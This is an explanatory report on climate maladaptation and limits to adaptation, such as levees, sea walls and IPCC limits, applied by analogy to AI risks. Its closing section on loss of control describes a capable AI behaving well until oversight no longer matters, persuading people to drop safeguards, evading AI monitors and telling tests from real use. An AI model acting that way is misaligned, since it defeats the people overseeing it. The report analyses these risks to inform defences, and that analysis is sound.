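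Most existing statistics don't show whether a change in recorded harm reflects a change in vulnerability. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024, but the increase could mean that Americans became easier to cheat or that criminals tried more often. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, so their counts rise with the use of AI and with journalists' interest in it. Counts of data breaches rise when a new law requires companies to report them.

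British banking figures come closer, because they include failed attempts. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, banks stopped 64% by value of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2023 and 67% in 2024. These percentages are roughly a success rate, but they aren't adjusted for changes in criminals' tools. They also exclude cases where a criminal tricks a customer into making the payment, which is where a cloned voice is most useful. Better bank security may push criminals towards tricking customers instead.

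A government could produce a better series by experiment. Each year, it could use the same copy of an openly available model, with the same instructions, to write phishing messages to staff at a random sample of organisations that had agreed to take part. If the share of staff who gave away a password fell from 12% to 6%, vulnerability to that capability would have halved. Running the same test with the newest model would show whether defences were improving as fast as models. If 12% of staff still gave away a password, organisations would have adapted just fast enough to offset the improvement in models.

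Such a test would miss deterrence, since it measures only what happens once somebody attacks. Volunteers are also probably better protected than everyone else. But the same approach would work for some more serious threats. Testers could send DNA suppliers the same disguised orders each year and count how many they filled, without anyone making a pathogen. No comparable test exists for a society's ability to recover control from AI systems that already make its most important decisions.

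## Case studies of adaptation that made things worse

Statistical studies average over thousands of places, so they can miss a measure that protects one town but floods the next. Researchers who follow individual projects have found many such cases of maladaptation. *Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010) applies the word to measures that harm other systems, sectors or social groups, or make them more vulnerable. This definition excludes measures that fail but only waste money.

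Schipper (2020), in a paper also called *Maladaptation*, gives a slightly different definition as the most accepted one: vulnerability "rebounds", so that the people a project was meant to help end up worse off. She treats harm to other people, or "shifting vulnerability", as a separate use of the word, and she would exclude side effects that have nothing to do with climate. In Peru, an adaptation project gave women small loans to start businesses, and domestic violence rose because men were jealous of the women's success. Schipper thinks that calling this maladaptation confuses the causes of vulnerability to climate change, but planners still have to count the harm.

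### Five types, in one city's water supply

Barnett and O'Neill use Melbourne, Australia, to illustrate five types of maladaptation. In 2007, after a decade of low rainfall, the state government announced a desalination plant that could supply 150 billion litres of water a year. It also announced a pipeline to bring another 75 billion from an irrigation district.

Some adaptation measures add to climate change. The usual example is air conditioning, which has greatly reduced American deaths from heat but can also raise emissions. Running Melbourne's desalination plant would release more than 900,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The plant's supporters promised enough new renewable energy to offset these emissions, but Barnett and O'Neill reply that the same energy could have cut existing emissions.

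Other measures put a disproportionate burden on the people most at risk. Melbourne's water charges would rise by about 11% a year from 2009 to 2013 to pay for the two projects. Poorer households spend more of their income on water and have fewer ways to cut their use.

A measure can also have a high opportunity cost, meaning the money would do more good elsewhere. The two projects would cost at least A$4.25 billion. According to a government study that Barnett and O'Neill cite, recycled wastewater could supply 42% more water for 60% of the cost. High opportunity cost is the least convincing of the five types, because an expensive measure makes people more vulnerable only if the money would otherwise have protected them.

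Large public projects can weaken people's incentive to adapt. Many Melbourne households had started to take shorter showers and collect rainwater, and a large new water supply would give them less reason to continue. A measure can also lock a society into one path for decades by committing money and institutions to it. Barnett and O'Neill give the example of Santa Barbara, California, which built a $34 million desalination plant in 1990 and, they write, never used it because the rain returned.

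### What went wrong in aid projects

The broadest review of such cases is *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues, 2021), which was prompted by a request from Norway's minister for development cooperation. It covers 34 studies of internationally funded projects. The researchers started with projects they already knew, then searched by keyword and followed up reference lists. They included only projects that had adaptation among their stated aims and had led to practical action.

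Some adaptation projects reinforced existing vulnerability. In northern Colombia, one project used a national register to choose who would get new housing after a disaster, but most of the people in greatest need couldn't manage the paperwork to get onto it. Other projects shifted vulnerability from one group to another. In Vietnam, dams and forest protection helped control floods in the lowlands but cut mountain communities off from land and forest they depended on. Others created new dangers. Ethiopian officials moved herders into permanent settlements to make them more resilient, but the move left many of them with less food.

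Eriksen and colleagues blame several mechanisms, starting with a shallow understanding of why people are vulnerable. Donors often hire outside consultants for a few months, who use indicators developed for another country. Local people, especially the poorest, then have little say in the design, which makes it easy for elites to capture the benefits, sometimes without anyone intending it. In São Tomé and Príncipe, projects helped only people who owned land, and small farmers ended up as casual labourers for larger landowners. A study of 27 donors in Malawi found that the areas in greatest need received proportionately less money, partly because donors preferred places that were easy to reach.

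Another mechanism is relabelling, in which aid agencies present an existing development project as adaptation because money for adaptation is available. In one Kenyan programme, about two thirds of 56 activities dealt mainly with familiar risks, and only a handful deliberately addressed the effects of climate change.

The last mechanism is that funders decide what counts as success. They tend to count the goods delivered and the people reached, and rarely check what happened to anyone outside the project. A public programme to teach people about AI fraud could easily have the same problem, because counting the people who finish the course is much easier than finding out whether criminals have switched to targeting people who never enrolled.

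Even similar projects had different outcomes. Moving farmers into commercial agriculture helped smallholders when the project protected their land rights and dealt with climate risks, but harmed them when the project favoured large growers. Among 111 rural water associations in Colombia, projects directed by outsiders worked less well than local projects and tended to crowd them out.

### Scoring the side effects

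Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023) treat adaptation and maladaptation as opposite ends of a scale, because the same measure can help in one place and harm in another. For *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, they used published case studies to score 24 kinds of measure on six criteria: ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, potential for deeper social change, and effects on people with low incomes, on women and girls, and on marginalised ethnic groups. Scores run from 1 (harmful) through 2 (neutral) to 4 (very beneficial). The average was 2.3, so adaptation has done slightly more good than harm on these criteria.

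| Kind of measure | Average score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier diets and less food waste | 3.2 | Lower emissions; potential for large-scale change |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 | Strong benefits for women and people with low incomes |
| Adjusting buildings to rising seas | 1.7 | Small changes; less help for households headed by women |
| Insurance | 1.4 | Often excludes poorer people; keeps existing arrangements in place |
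| Sea walls and other hard coastal defences | 1.0 | Harm to neighbouring coasts; priority for wealthy areas; emissions |

None of the six criteria directly measures how well a sea wall keeps out the sea. A wall that saved thousands of lives could still score badly for using a lot of concrete, causing erosion and doing little to change how people behind it live. The scores are a useful guide to side effects, but they are not enough on their own to decide whether to build the wall.

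### How levees draw people onto flood plains

The best-studied form of maladaptation involves levees, the banks that keep a river from flooding the land beside it. The American geographer Gilbert White described the problem in his 1945 work *Human Adjustment to Floods*. *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a profile by the Association of State Floodplain Managers, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

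A levee stops the small floods that used to come every few years. The land behind it then looks safe, so its price rises and people build there. Without regular floods, residents also think less about the danger and prepare less. Eventually a flood rises above the levee, or the levee breaks, and the water reaches far more houses than it would have before the levee was built. Researchers call this growth of settlement behind levees the levee effect.

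White's group at the University of Chicago later looked for this pattern across the United States. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the group found that average annual flood losses had kept rising even though the country had spent $4 billion on flood protection over 21 years. That fits White's argument but doesn't prove it, because losses would also rise if Americans were building more everywhere.

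Modern studies compare land protected by levees with other land. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared house-building before and after a new levee with house-building in areas without one. New levees raised the rate of building by more than 50%, and the effect lasted for decades, though it faded. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of levees with about 70 years of land-use data, and found that after levee construction, urban growth accelerated more on the protected land than in the surrounding county.

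These studies measure construction rather than flood damage, so they don't show that levees do more harm than good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town has 100 houses on a flood plain, each with average flood damage of £2,000 a year. Small floods cause £1,500 of this. The other £500 comes from a rare large flood, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do £50,000 of damage to each house. A levee would stop only the small floods. The town would grow to 200 houses without the levee and 250 with it.

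| | No levee, 200 houses | Levee, 250 houses |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage a year | £400,000 | £125,000 |
| Damage in the large flood | £10 million | £12.5 million |

The levee cuts average losses by more than two thirds, even after the extra building, but makes the worst flood 25% more costly. Whether that counts as maladaptation depends on whether the town could recover from the worst flood. A levee can also help some of the homes behind it and harm others. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a district where levees prevented $51 million of damage a year but increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them.

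The levee effect is stronger if people expect the government to rescue them. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) starts from an argument that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made in 1977. A government may not want houses on a flood plain, but once they are there it will protect them. Builders know this, so they build, and the government then adds levees. In the paper's simulation, a government that can commit in advance lets its levees gradually wear out, while one that can't builds far more of them and draws three to four times as many people onto the flood plain. AI companies might reason in the same way if they expect governments to pay for the defences their products make necessary, though nobody has tested this.

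Governments can weaken the levee effect by restricting what people build, and Ding and colleagues find signs that American laws gradually reversed it. But the restrictions stop at the edge of the official flood plain, while the risk of flooding continues beyond it. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* found that 24% of the country's developed land in 2019 lay in zones right next to the official flood plain.

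### A sea wall in Fiji

Schipper describes a case in Fiji where people built sea walls to keep out a rising sea. The walls trapped storm water that would have run off into the sea, so the people living closest became more exposed to hazards. The walls also changed where the sea deposited sediment, which made people elsewhere along the coast more vulnerable and threatened marine life. Meanwhile, residents felt safe enough to stay where they were.

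The walls harmed the people behind them as well as their neighbours. Reckien and colleagues give a larger example from Colombia, where 1,484 hard structures, mostly protecting tourist areas, have caused substantial erosion. These cases are good evidence of how a wall can do harm, but to judge whether the coast would be better off without it, researchers would also have to measure the flooding it prevented.

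### Army levees, evaluated in 2025

Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, measured the gains and losses from levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers has built since 1990 by comparing sale prices of the same houses before and after construction. Protected houses gained 3–4% in value. Nearby houses outside the levees lost 1–5%, because water that can't spread over the protected land can flow toward them instead.

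In an earlier draft, Bradt and Aldy (2023) estimated that homeowners protected by levees gained a total of $862 million, while their neighbours lost $631 million. The neighbours' losses therefore offset nearly three quarters of the gains. About 30% of the projects pushed some of the risk into another county, whose residents had no vote in the county that wanted the levee. For most of the levees with available cost data, the costs exceeded the benefits.

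House prices are an imperfect measure because they reflect only the risks buyers know about, and the calculation leaves out wider effects on the regional economy. But Bradt and Aldy's study is much better evidence than a single case, because it includes levees whether or not anything had gone wrong.

### The problem of hindsight

Barnett and O'Neill judged Melbourne's desalination plant a mistake before it opened, so their verdict did not rely on hindsight. Whether it looks right depends on when the plant is assessed. The drought broke in 2010, and the plant was ready in 2012 but stood idle until 2017. Melbourne has drawn on it in several years since. Santa Barbara, whose plant was the example of a useless investment, restarted it in 2017 after years of drought.

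A desalination plant may be worth having even if it stands idle in wet years, just as fire insurance isn't a waste just because the house never burns down. It is fairer to judge the decision by what planners could have known when they made it. That makes Barnett and O'Neill's evidence about cheaper alternatives relevant and the later weather mostly irrelevant.

Critics also need to compare a project with what would have happened without it. A project can have helped farmers even if their harvest losses rose from 5% before it to 8% after it, because a worsening drought might otherwise have raised those losses to 12%. Several of Eriksen's co-authors argue in Carbon Brief's *Guest post* that successful adaptation is hard to pin down but that people can recognise when it goes wrong. That is too optimistic, because both judgements need the same comparison. Barnett and O'Neill pass on other researchers'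 warning that outsiders often described herders as maladapting when they moved during droughts, although detailed studies found that the herders were following a long-established and sensible routine.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Eriksen and colleagues began with projects they knew, and Reckien and colleagues acknowledge biases in which cases researchers choose and report. A project that backfires makes a more interesting paper than one that works as intended. These reviews therefore can't show how often adaptation makes things worse. They are much better evidence of how it does so, and planners can use them to look for the same mechanisms elsewhere.

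### AI measures that could backfire

For AI, the equivalent of raising emissions is a measure that strengthens dangerous capabilities or helps them spread. The other four types apply to AI with little change.

The clearest case so far is software that tries to detect AI-written text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by people taking an English exam for foreign speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, while they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. The share wrongly labelled fell to about 12% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign speakers' essays, so students could use AI to make being flagged less likely.

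That is good evidence of a burden on a vulnerable group, at least for the detectors of 2023. Some detectors have since improved a great deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector almost never flagged human writing unless the passage was short. But even a low error rate produces many false accusations when many papers are checked. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off its detector in 2023 after working out that a 1% error rate would have falsely flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had checked the year before. Detectors may also weaken the incentive to adapt by letting universities put off designing better exams, but this is only a conjecture.

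Rules that require a person to approve an AI system's decisions could give false assurance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require.

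A reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors is better than no reviewer, so this isn't yet maladaptation. The rule makes things worse only if officials feel protected by it, as people do behind a levee, and so hand more important decisions to the system. Green argues, plausibly, that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems in this way, but nobody has measured this effect as Georgic and Klaiber measured house-building. It is worth measuring because human approval is one of the few defences that Bernardi and colleagues offer against the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers.

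Defensive tools can also help attackers. Security firms use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate break-ins, and criminals have used pirated copies to carry out real ones. In 2024 police in several countries shut down nearly 600 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies. Even a repair can help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley and colleagues (2008) compared five Microsoft programs before and after repairs and automatically produced ways to exploit the flaws within minutes. A repair therefore protects organisations that install it promptly but leaves those that can't in more danger than before, much like the houses just outside a new levee. These effects are well established for ordinary software, but it is an open question whether they outweigh the benefits when AI finds the flaws. The history of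 fuzzers suggests that defenders can gain more than attackers.

Finally, governments and companies may come to depend on AI developers for protection against AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals and airlines around the world. This showed that protection can become a common point of failure. A further concern, which is important but still conjecture, is that depending on AI companies for protection could make prevention harder. A government whose hospitals rely on one company's model for their security would find it hard to order that company to withdraw the model. Payments for this protection would also help fund more capable models, much as air conditioning protects people from heat but contributes to global warming.

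Any of these measures could take money from other things that protect people. Wolstenholme (2026) argues in *Adaptation as a catalyst for social change* that cuts to public services leave communities more vulnerable to shocks. If a government paid for specialised AI defences by cutting the staff who keep hospitals and water plants running, it could easily lose more resilience than it gained.

### A check for planners

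Barnett and O'Neill suggest turning their five types into questions for planners to ask before spending the money. With additions from the other cases, a short check for an AI measure could be:

1. Does it strengthen the dangerous capability or help it spread?
2. Who could end up worse off, including people outside the programme?
3. What would happen without it, and what else could the money do?
4. What will people stop doing, or start doing, once they feel protected?
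5. How bad would a failure be, and how easily could anyone reverse the measure?
6. What result would make the planner stop or change it?

Suppose a government wants to use AI to find flaws in the software that controls water plants and then publish repairs. It expects to find a serious flaw in a program that 100 plants use. The figures are invented.

The AI system already exists and stays with the government, so the search spreads little, but publishing the repair shows attackers where the flaw was. This could leave the 20 plants that can't shut down to install it worse off. Without the programme, there is a 2% chance each year that attackers find the flaw themselves and hit all 100 plants, for an expected loss of 2 plants. If the government publishes the repair, 80 plants are safe, but there is a 30% chance that attackers hit the other 20 before they can install it, which raises the expected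 loss to 6 plants.

The government could instead spend part of the money on engineers and spare equipment for those 20 plants before publishing anything. If that leaves only 5 unrepaired, the expected loss falls to 1.5. To address the fourth question, it could require plants to keep their manual controls and keep practising with them, since managers might otherwise drop both once they trust the AI system. Manual controls would also limit the damage if the system missed a flaw. The government can't retract a published repair, so it should decide the order of these steps in advance.

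By the same figures, publishing the repair does more good than harm as long as no more than 6 plants remain unrepaired, so the government should hold it back if more do. The government also has to keep revising that limit. If better AI tools raise the chance that attackers find the flaw without the published repair from 2% to 10%, the expected loss from doing nothing rises to 10 plants, and the government should publish even if 33 plants remain unrepaired.

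## Reviews and expert assessments of the limits to adaptation

Systematic reviews avoid some of the selection bias in case studies by fixing the search terms and inclusion rules in advance, then collecting every study that fits. The most ambitious one on adaptation is *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change* (Berrang-Ford, Siders and colleagues, 2021).

### A search through 48,816 articles

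Berrang-Ford and colleagues looked for studies of adaptation that people had actually carried out. Their search for publications from 2013 to 2019 returned 48,816 articles, too many to read. They sorted 4,500 by hand and used the results to train software that sorted the rest. A network of 126 researchers then read the articles that remained, with at least two people on each, and kept 1,682. Most of the rejected articles assessed vulnerability, modelled possible measures or discussed obstacles.

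Only 58 of the 1,682 articles (3.4%) formally assessed whether a measure had reduced risk, and only 30 (1.8%) included primary evidence of a reduction, such as larger harvests. The readers found at least implicit evidence of lower risk in 62% of the articles, but the authors had often assumed the benefit without measuring it.

Most of the adaptation was small and local. About 82% of the articles described action by individuals or households, such as farmers planting drought-tolerant crops, 36% by national governments and 9% by corporations. The researchers also looked for transformational adaptation, judging how deep, wide and fast the changes were and whether they overcame known obstacles. No region or sector scored high overall, and wider changes seemed to take longer.

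Berrang-Ford and colleagues warn that missing evidence doesn't mean adaptation failed. Their search covered only articles that referred to climate change in the title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed a study of air conditioning or cyclone shelters that never mentioned the climate. This helps explain why the stocktake found so little even though deaths in disasters have fallen so far. *Adaptation constraints in scenarios of socio-economic development* adds that most adaptation projects never appear in scientific papers. A search for "adaptation to AI" would also miss relevant cases, since a bank that changes its login system rarely describes the change that way.

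### How the IPCC grades its confidence

The IPCC reviews the published research on a question and grades its confidence in each conclusion, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, the IPCC chapter on limits by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, reports with high confidence that there is "negligible evidence" that existing responses are adequate to reduce climate risk. The high confidence applies to this gap in the research, and the chapter also reports some evidence that vulnerability to floods and extreme heat has fallen.

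The chapter isn't independent confirmation of the stocktake. Berrang-Ford was one of its lead authors, and it uses the same database.

### What gets in the way

A follow-up review searched the 1,682 articles for constraints, meaning anything that makes adaptation harder, and found constraints or limits in 1,239 of them. About three quarters of those 1,239 articles identified constraints without linking them to a limit, and only nine discussed in any detail how much social or environmental change would bring people to a limit.

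The most common constraints were problems with governance, institutions and policy, followed by lack of money. Both appeared in about half the articles, while physical obstacles such as rivers and coastlines appeared in 13%. *Solvable constraints and unsolvable limits to global climate adaptation*, a later review of food security among coastal Indigenous peoples, also found that governance was the main constraint.

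Constraints or limits appeared in 79% of the articles on small islands, compared with 62% of those on Europe and 58% of those on Australasia. Articles on small islands were also the most likely to list four or more constraints, whereas European ones often listed only one. The number of constraints matters because they interact, so a loan for a desalination plant is little use to an island with no engineer to run it. Articles on oceans and coasts made up only 11% of the total but were the most likely of any sector to link constraints to limits.

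These percentages measure how often researchers mention an obstacle, which is only loosely related to how much the obstacle matters. Still, if governments and lenders cause most of the difficulty, much of the adaptation that looks impossible could become possible.

### The point where adapting stops working

Dow, Berkhout and Preston (2013), in *Limits to adaptation*, set out the idea of a limit that the IPCC adopted the following year. They divide risks into acceptable, tolerable and intolerable. People can ignore an acceptable risk and can adapt to keep a tolerable one within bounds. People reach a limit when nothing they can do will protect their objectives from intolerable risk.

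Suppose a farmer can live with losing one harvest in ten but would go bankrupt if she lost one in four. Drought now threatens one harvest in three, and irrigation would only reduce that to one in four, so she has reached a limit. She can keep farming until her money runs out, or she can change her objective and find other work. Another farmer with savings might be far from a limit on the same land.

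The limit is soft if a cheaper pump or a new kind of seed could still save the farm, and hard if no further measure ever could. The IPCC's 2022 assessment linked many limits to levels of global warming above the pre-industrial average:

| System | Limit | When it appears | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some warm-water coral reefs, coastal wetlands and rainforests | Hard | Already reached | High |
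| Households on some low-lying coasts; many small farmers | Soft | Already reached | Medium |
| Outdoor work and other exposure to heat | Soft and hard | From 1.5°C | High |
| Fresh water on small islands and in regions that depend on glaciers and snow | Potentially hard | Above 1.5°C | Medium |
| Several staple crops, especially in the tropics | Soft | By 2°C | High |
| Water management | Soft in many regions, hard in parts of Europe | By 3°C | Medium |

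### Reefs, islands and humid heat

Coral reefs are the clearest case of a hard limit. When the water gets too warm, corals expel the algae that feed them, and they starve if the heat lasts. A 2018 IPCC special report projected that reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C. People can help reefs recover by reducing pollution and overfishing, but they can't cool the sea. The same warming can leave villagers who fish on the reef facing a soft limit, because they may be able to find other food and work.

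Low-lying islands face both soft and hard limits. Many households could raise their homes or build defences if they had the money, so their limit is soft. Fresh water is harder to replace. On many atolls it comes from rain that collects underground in a thin layer above the salt water, and the sea can contaminate that layer. The IPCC calls this only a potential hard limit, which makes sense because the limit is soft for an island that can afford desalination.

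People can also bring a limit to adaptation closer. Duvat and Magnan (2019), in *Rapid human-driven undermining of atoll island capacity to adjust*, examined 608 islands in the Maldives, home to 86% of the country's population. Undisturbed islands can adjust as waves move sand and broken coral around them. Over the decade studied, people changed the islands more than the ocean did, and human disturbance had weakened or destroyed this ability to adjust on most of the inhabited and exploited islands.

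Outdoor work in humid heat faces both soft and hard limits to adaptation. The body cools itself as sweat evaporates, and humid air slows evaporation. Employers can offer shade and breaks, move work to the night or buy machines with cooled cabs. If they can't afford these measures, the limit is soft. But the usual theoretical estimate is that nobody can survive more than a few hours at a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of 35°C, even while resting in the shade. This limit is hard because no training or medicine can overcome it. O'Neill and colleagues expect maximum temperatures to pass the threshold for survival across most of South Asia at 4.5°C of warming, though with low confidence.

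### The harm that remains

Residual harm is what people suffer after both prevention and adaptation, and some of it occurs well before any limit to adaptation is reached. In an invented example, warming threatens a coastal district with £100 million of damage. Its defences prevent £40 million. Preventing another £15 million would cost more than the damage itself, £20 million is preventable if the district can get a loan, and no defence could prevent the remaining £25 million. Residual harm is therefore £60 million. The loan would cut it to £40 million, before counting repayments. Less warming could reduce every part of it, including the £25 million that no defence could prevent.

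According to the IPCC, residual harm grows with warming and falls mostly on the poorest people. It can also lead to more harm, because a country that has just paid for one disaster has less to spend on preparing for the next. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies in which the economic effects of a cyclone lasted 15 to 20 years, although others find that economies recover from climate disasters after about two years.

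Small island states used these limits to argue for more prevention. If adaptation can't save an island's water supply above 1.5°C of warming, its government needs the rest of the world to stop warming before it reaches that level. The 2015 Paris Agreement made limiting warming to 1.5°C an aim and recognised loss and damage as a separate problem, which later led to a fund.

The argument for prevention works for hard limits. On its own, a soft limit is a better reason to lend the district its £20 million. But the IPCC also expects adaptation to become less effective as warming increases, so prevention also keeps existing defences useful. In the model with ten units of effort, harm beyond a hard limit belongs in U, while harm beyond a soft limit could move into R if someone pays. The reviews show that U is already above zero for climate change and rises with temperature, but they don't estimate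 its size.

### Who decides what is intolerable

The definition of a limit depends on the word "intolerable", and people disagree about what they can tolerate. A paper by Dow and Berkhout for PERN, a research network on population and the environment, quotes a description of limits as "mutable, subjective, and socially-constructed". For example, an islander who moves to New Zealand and earns more might say that she has lost her country, even though an economist might say that she has adapted.

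Juhola, Bouwer and colleagues (2024), in *A new dynamic framework is required to assess adaptation limits*, say that research on social limits has made little progress in ten years. They propose judging limits by whether people can still secure basic needs, working ecosystems, economic capacity and democratic government. They acknowledge that weighting these objectives differently would probably give very different results, so their framework makes the value judgements explicit but still depends on them. *Structural and Psycho-Social Limits to Climate Change Adaptation*, a study of the Great Barrier Reef region, adds that how people understand and experience climate change can limit what they do about it.

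Some researchers would drop the idea of a soft limit and speak only of barriers, which people can in theory remove. But a loan scheme that could exist in 2040 does not help a family whose house floods this year. Describing an island as past its limit also carries a risk, because donors may then stop investing in it and make the prediction come true.

The criticism is right about most soft limits and about which losses should count. It is much weaker against hard limits in nature, such as the temperature at which corals bleach, which does not depend on what people think of corals.

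### Living through an overshoot

*As Climate Overshoot Looms, Did COP31 Deliver Progress on Climate Action* (Guy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) says the United Nations climate conference of November 2026 took place amid a "reckoning" that the world is overshooting 1.5°C. In an overshoot, warming passes a target and later comes back down, which requires removing carbon dioxide from the air. If the removal worked, some of the limits in the table might be temporary.

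A later fall in temperature is little help to planners, because they have to prepare for the peak, as a town does when it builds a sea wall. According to *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, even if an impact were almost fully reversible, the prospect of reversal would affect today's decisions only for plans that look 50 years ahead or more. The European Union's adaptation strategy looks just three decades ahead.

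Some losses also persist after warming has peaked. *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* simulates warming that reaches 3°C and then declines. In this scenario, the world's glaciers have lost 11% more mass by 2500 than if warming had stopped at 1.5°C. Glaciers that grow back store water as ice, so rivers downstream carry even less than they would if the glaciers had stabilised.

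Speed greatly affects the risk of abrupt, self-sustaining changes. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* gives a median risk of such a change by 2300 of 45% under 2020 policies, compared with 2% if warming overshoots substantially but returns below 1.5°C by 2100.

AI could produce something like an overshoot if attackers get a capability several years before defenders catch up. Better defences might eventually bring the risk back down, but a pandemic that started in the meantime would kill people even if vaccines came later.

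### Limits of speed and limits of kind

Coastal wetlands can rise with the sea by trapping sediment, and the IPCC says that they protect the shore until the sea rises faster than they can build up. A marsh that gains 5 millimetres a year keeps up with a sea rising 4 millimetres a year, but if the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, the marsh falls 15 centimetres behind in 50 years. This limit depends on how fast the sea rises, so slowing the rise removes it. The body's limit in humid heat does not depend on the speed of warming, because a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C is as deadly in 2100 as in 2050.

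The same distinction helps with AI. Delaying a capability may be enough when people could adapt to it but need more time, provided they use the delay. If they couldn't adapt however long they had, a delay only postpones the problem, unless someone uses the time to make the systems themselves safe or to agree on lasting restrictions.

AI has no equivalent of the climate stocktake, so any classification of its harms rests on argument. A plausible one looks like this:

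| Harm | Main limit | What could move the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on under-defended hospitals | Soft (money and staff) | Shared security teams, modern equipment, practised backups |
| Attacks that arrive before repairs | Soft (speed) | Early warning to defenders, machines that can run offline |
| Job losses where labour institutions are weak | Soft for incomes, possibly hard for some occupations | Payment systems, social insurance |
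| Engineered pandemics | Speed, with a hard core | Masks, clean air, faster vaccines |
| Irreversible concentration of power | Kind, once complete | Independent institutions, built beforehand |
| Loss of control to systems more capable than people | Kind, once complete | Fewer powers for AI systems, fallbacks that work without them |

### Hospitals, repairs and jobs

In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version Microsoft no longer supported. The limit was soft because the means of adapting existed but these organisations hadn't used them.

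AI makes slow patching more dangerous by shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. If a hospital takes 60 days to install a repair and criminals take 90 to exploit the flaw, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts the 90 days to 5, the hospital is exposed for 55. Faster patching can shorten that exposure, and scanners that work without a network connection give staff more time. No patching schedule helps with a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so the hospital also needs to be able to treat patients while its computers are down. Juhola and colleagues suggest that societies are most likely to reach limits to adaptation when several hazards strike together, and a cyberattack during an epidemic would be an example.

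For jobs, the limit depends on what people are trying to protect. In March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers left idle by the pandemic, and employers could claim the money a month later. It could move that fast because the tax authority already had payroll records for almost every employee. A country where most people work informally has no such records and would need years to build them, which is a soft limit on protecting incomes. If AI came to do some kinds of work better and more cheaply than any person, retraining people for that work would fail however much a government spent. Like the fishing village beside the dead reef, a society might still keep its people fed, but some would lose a way of life they valued.

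### Pandemics that outrun the response

Engineered pandemics look like a hard limit because a virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine. The first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine came about 11 months after the coronavirus genome was published in January 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to cut that to 100 days.

The best argument that people can adapt is that much of the protection requires no knowledge of the virus. Suppose 100 people are infected, the number doubles every 5 days, and a vaccine is ready after 100 days. By then there have been 20 doublings, and about 105 million people are infected. If good masks and cleaner indoor air stretch the doubling time to 10 days, there are 10 doublings and about 102,000 infections.

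But an attacker could plan around this. They could release a virus in many cities at once, or choose one that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill, so that the 100 days start late. They could also release a second virus that the vaccine doesn't stop. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

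Even so, the limit seems to be mostly how fast a society can respond. Masks for the workers who keep food, water and power running would help against almost any airborne virus, and a government can buy them in advance. But preparation can't save people who die before anyone notices the outbreak. If a virus were lethal enough and hard enough to detect, that number could be enormous, so there is still a case for keeping people from getting the means to make one.

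### Power that nobody can take back

A small group could use AI to take control of a country and keep it. Societies might be able to adapt even to this, because dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and many have fallen when enough of those people stopped obeying. Societies can strengthen that check in advance with independent courts, divided control over the most capable AI systems and rules against AI systems that answer to one person.

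But this check works only while rulers need people. If AI systems can do the policing, the administration and most of the work, a general strike no longer threatens those in power. Past dictatorships are then weak evidence of what to expect, much as a levee's record in small floods is weak evidence of how it will hold in a large one. Until AI can replace people in these roles, the obstacles to adaptation are mostly political and therefore soft. Once it can, few ways to adapt remain unless other countries can intervene.

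Loss of control to AI systems more capable than people raises a stronger form of the same problem. The best case for adaptation starts from the fact that even a very capable system would need electricity, computers, money and human cooperation, at least at first. People could keep AI systems out of critical positions, practise running essential services without them and maintain the means to shut down data centres. If people lost control gradually, minor failures might give warning, and other AI systems could help people notice.

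The reply is that a system more capable than its overseers would expect these measures. It could behave well until they no longer mattered, or persuade people to abandon them because they were expensive. AI systems used to monitor it might share its faults. The warnings may also never come. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

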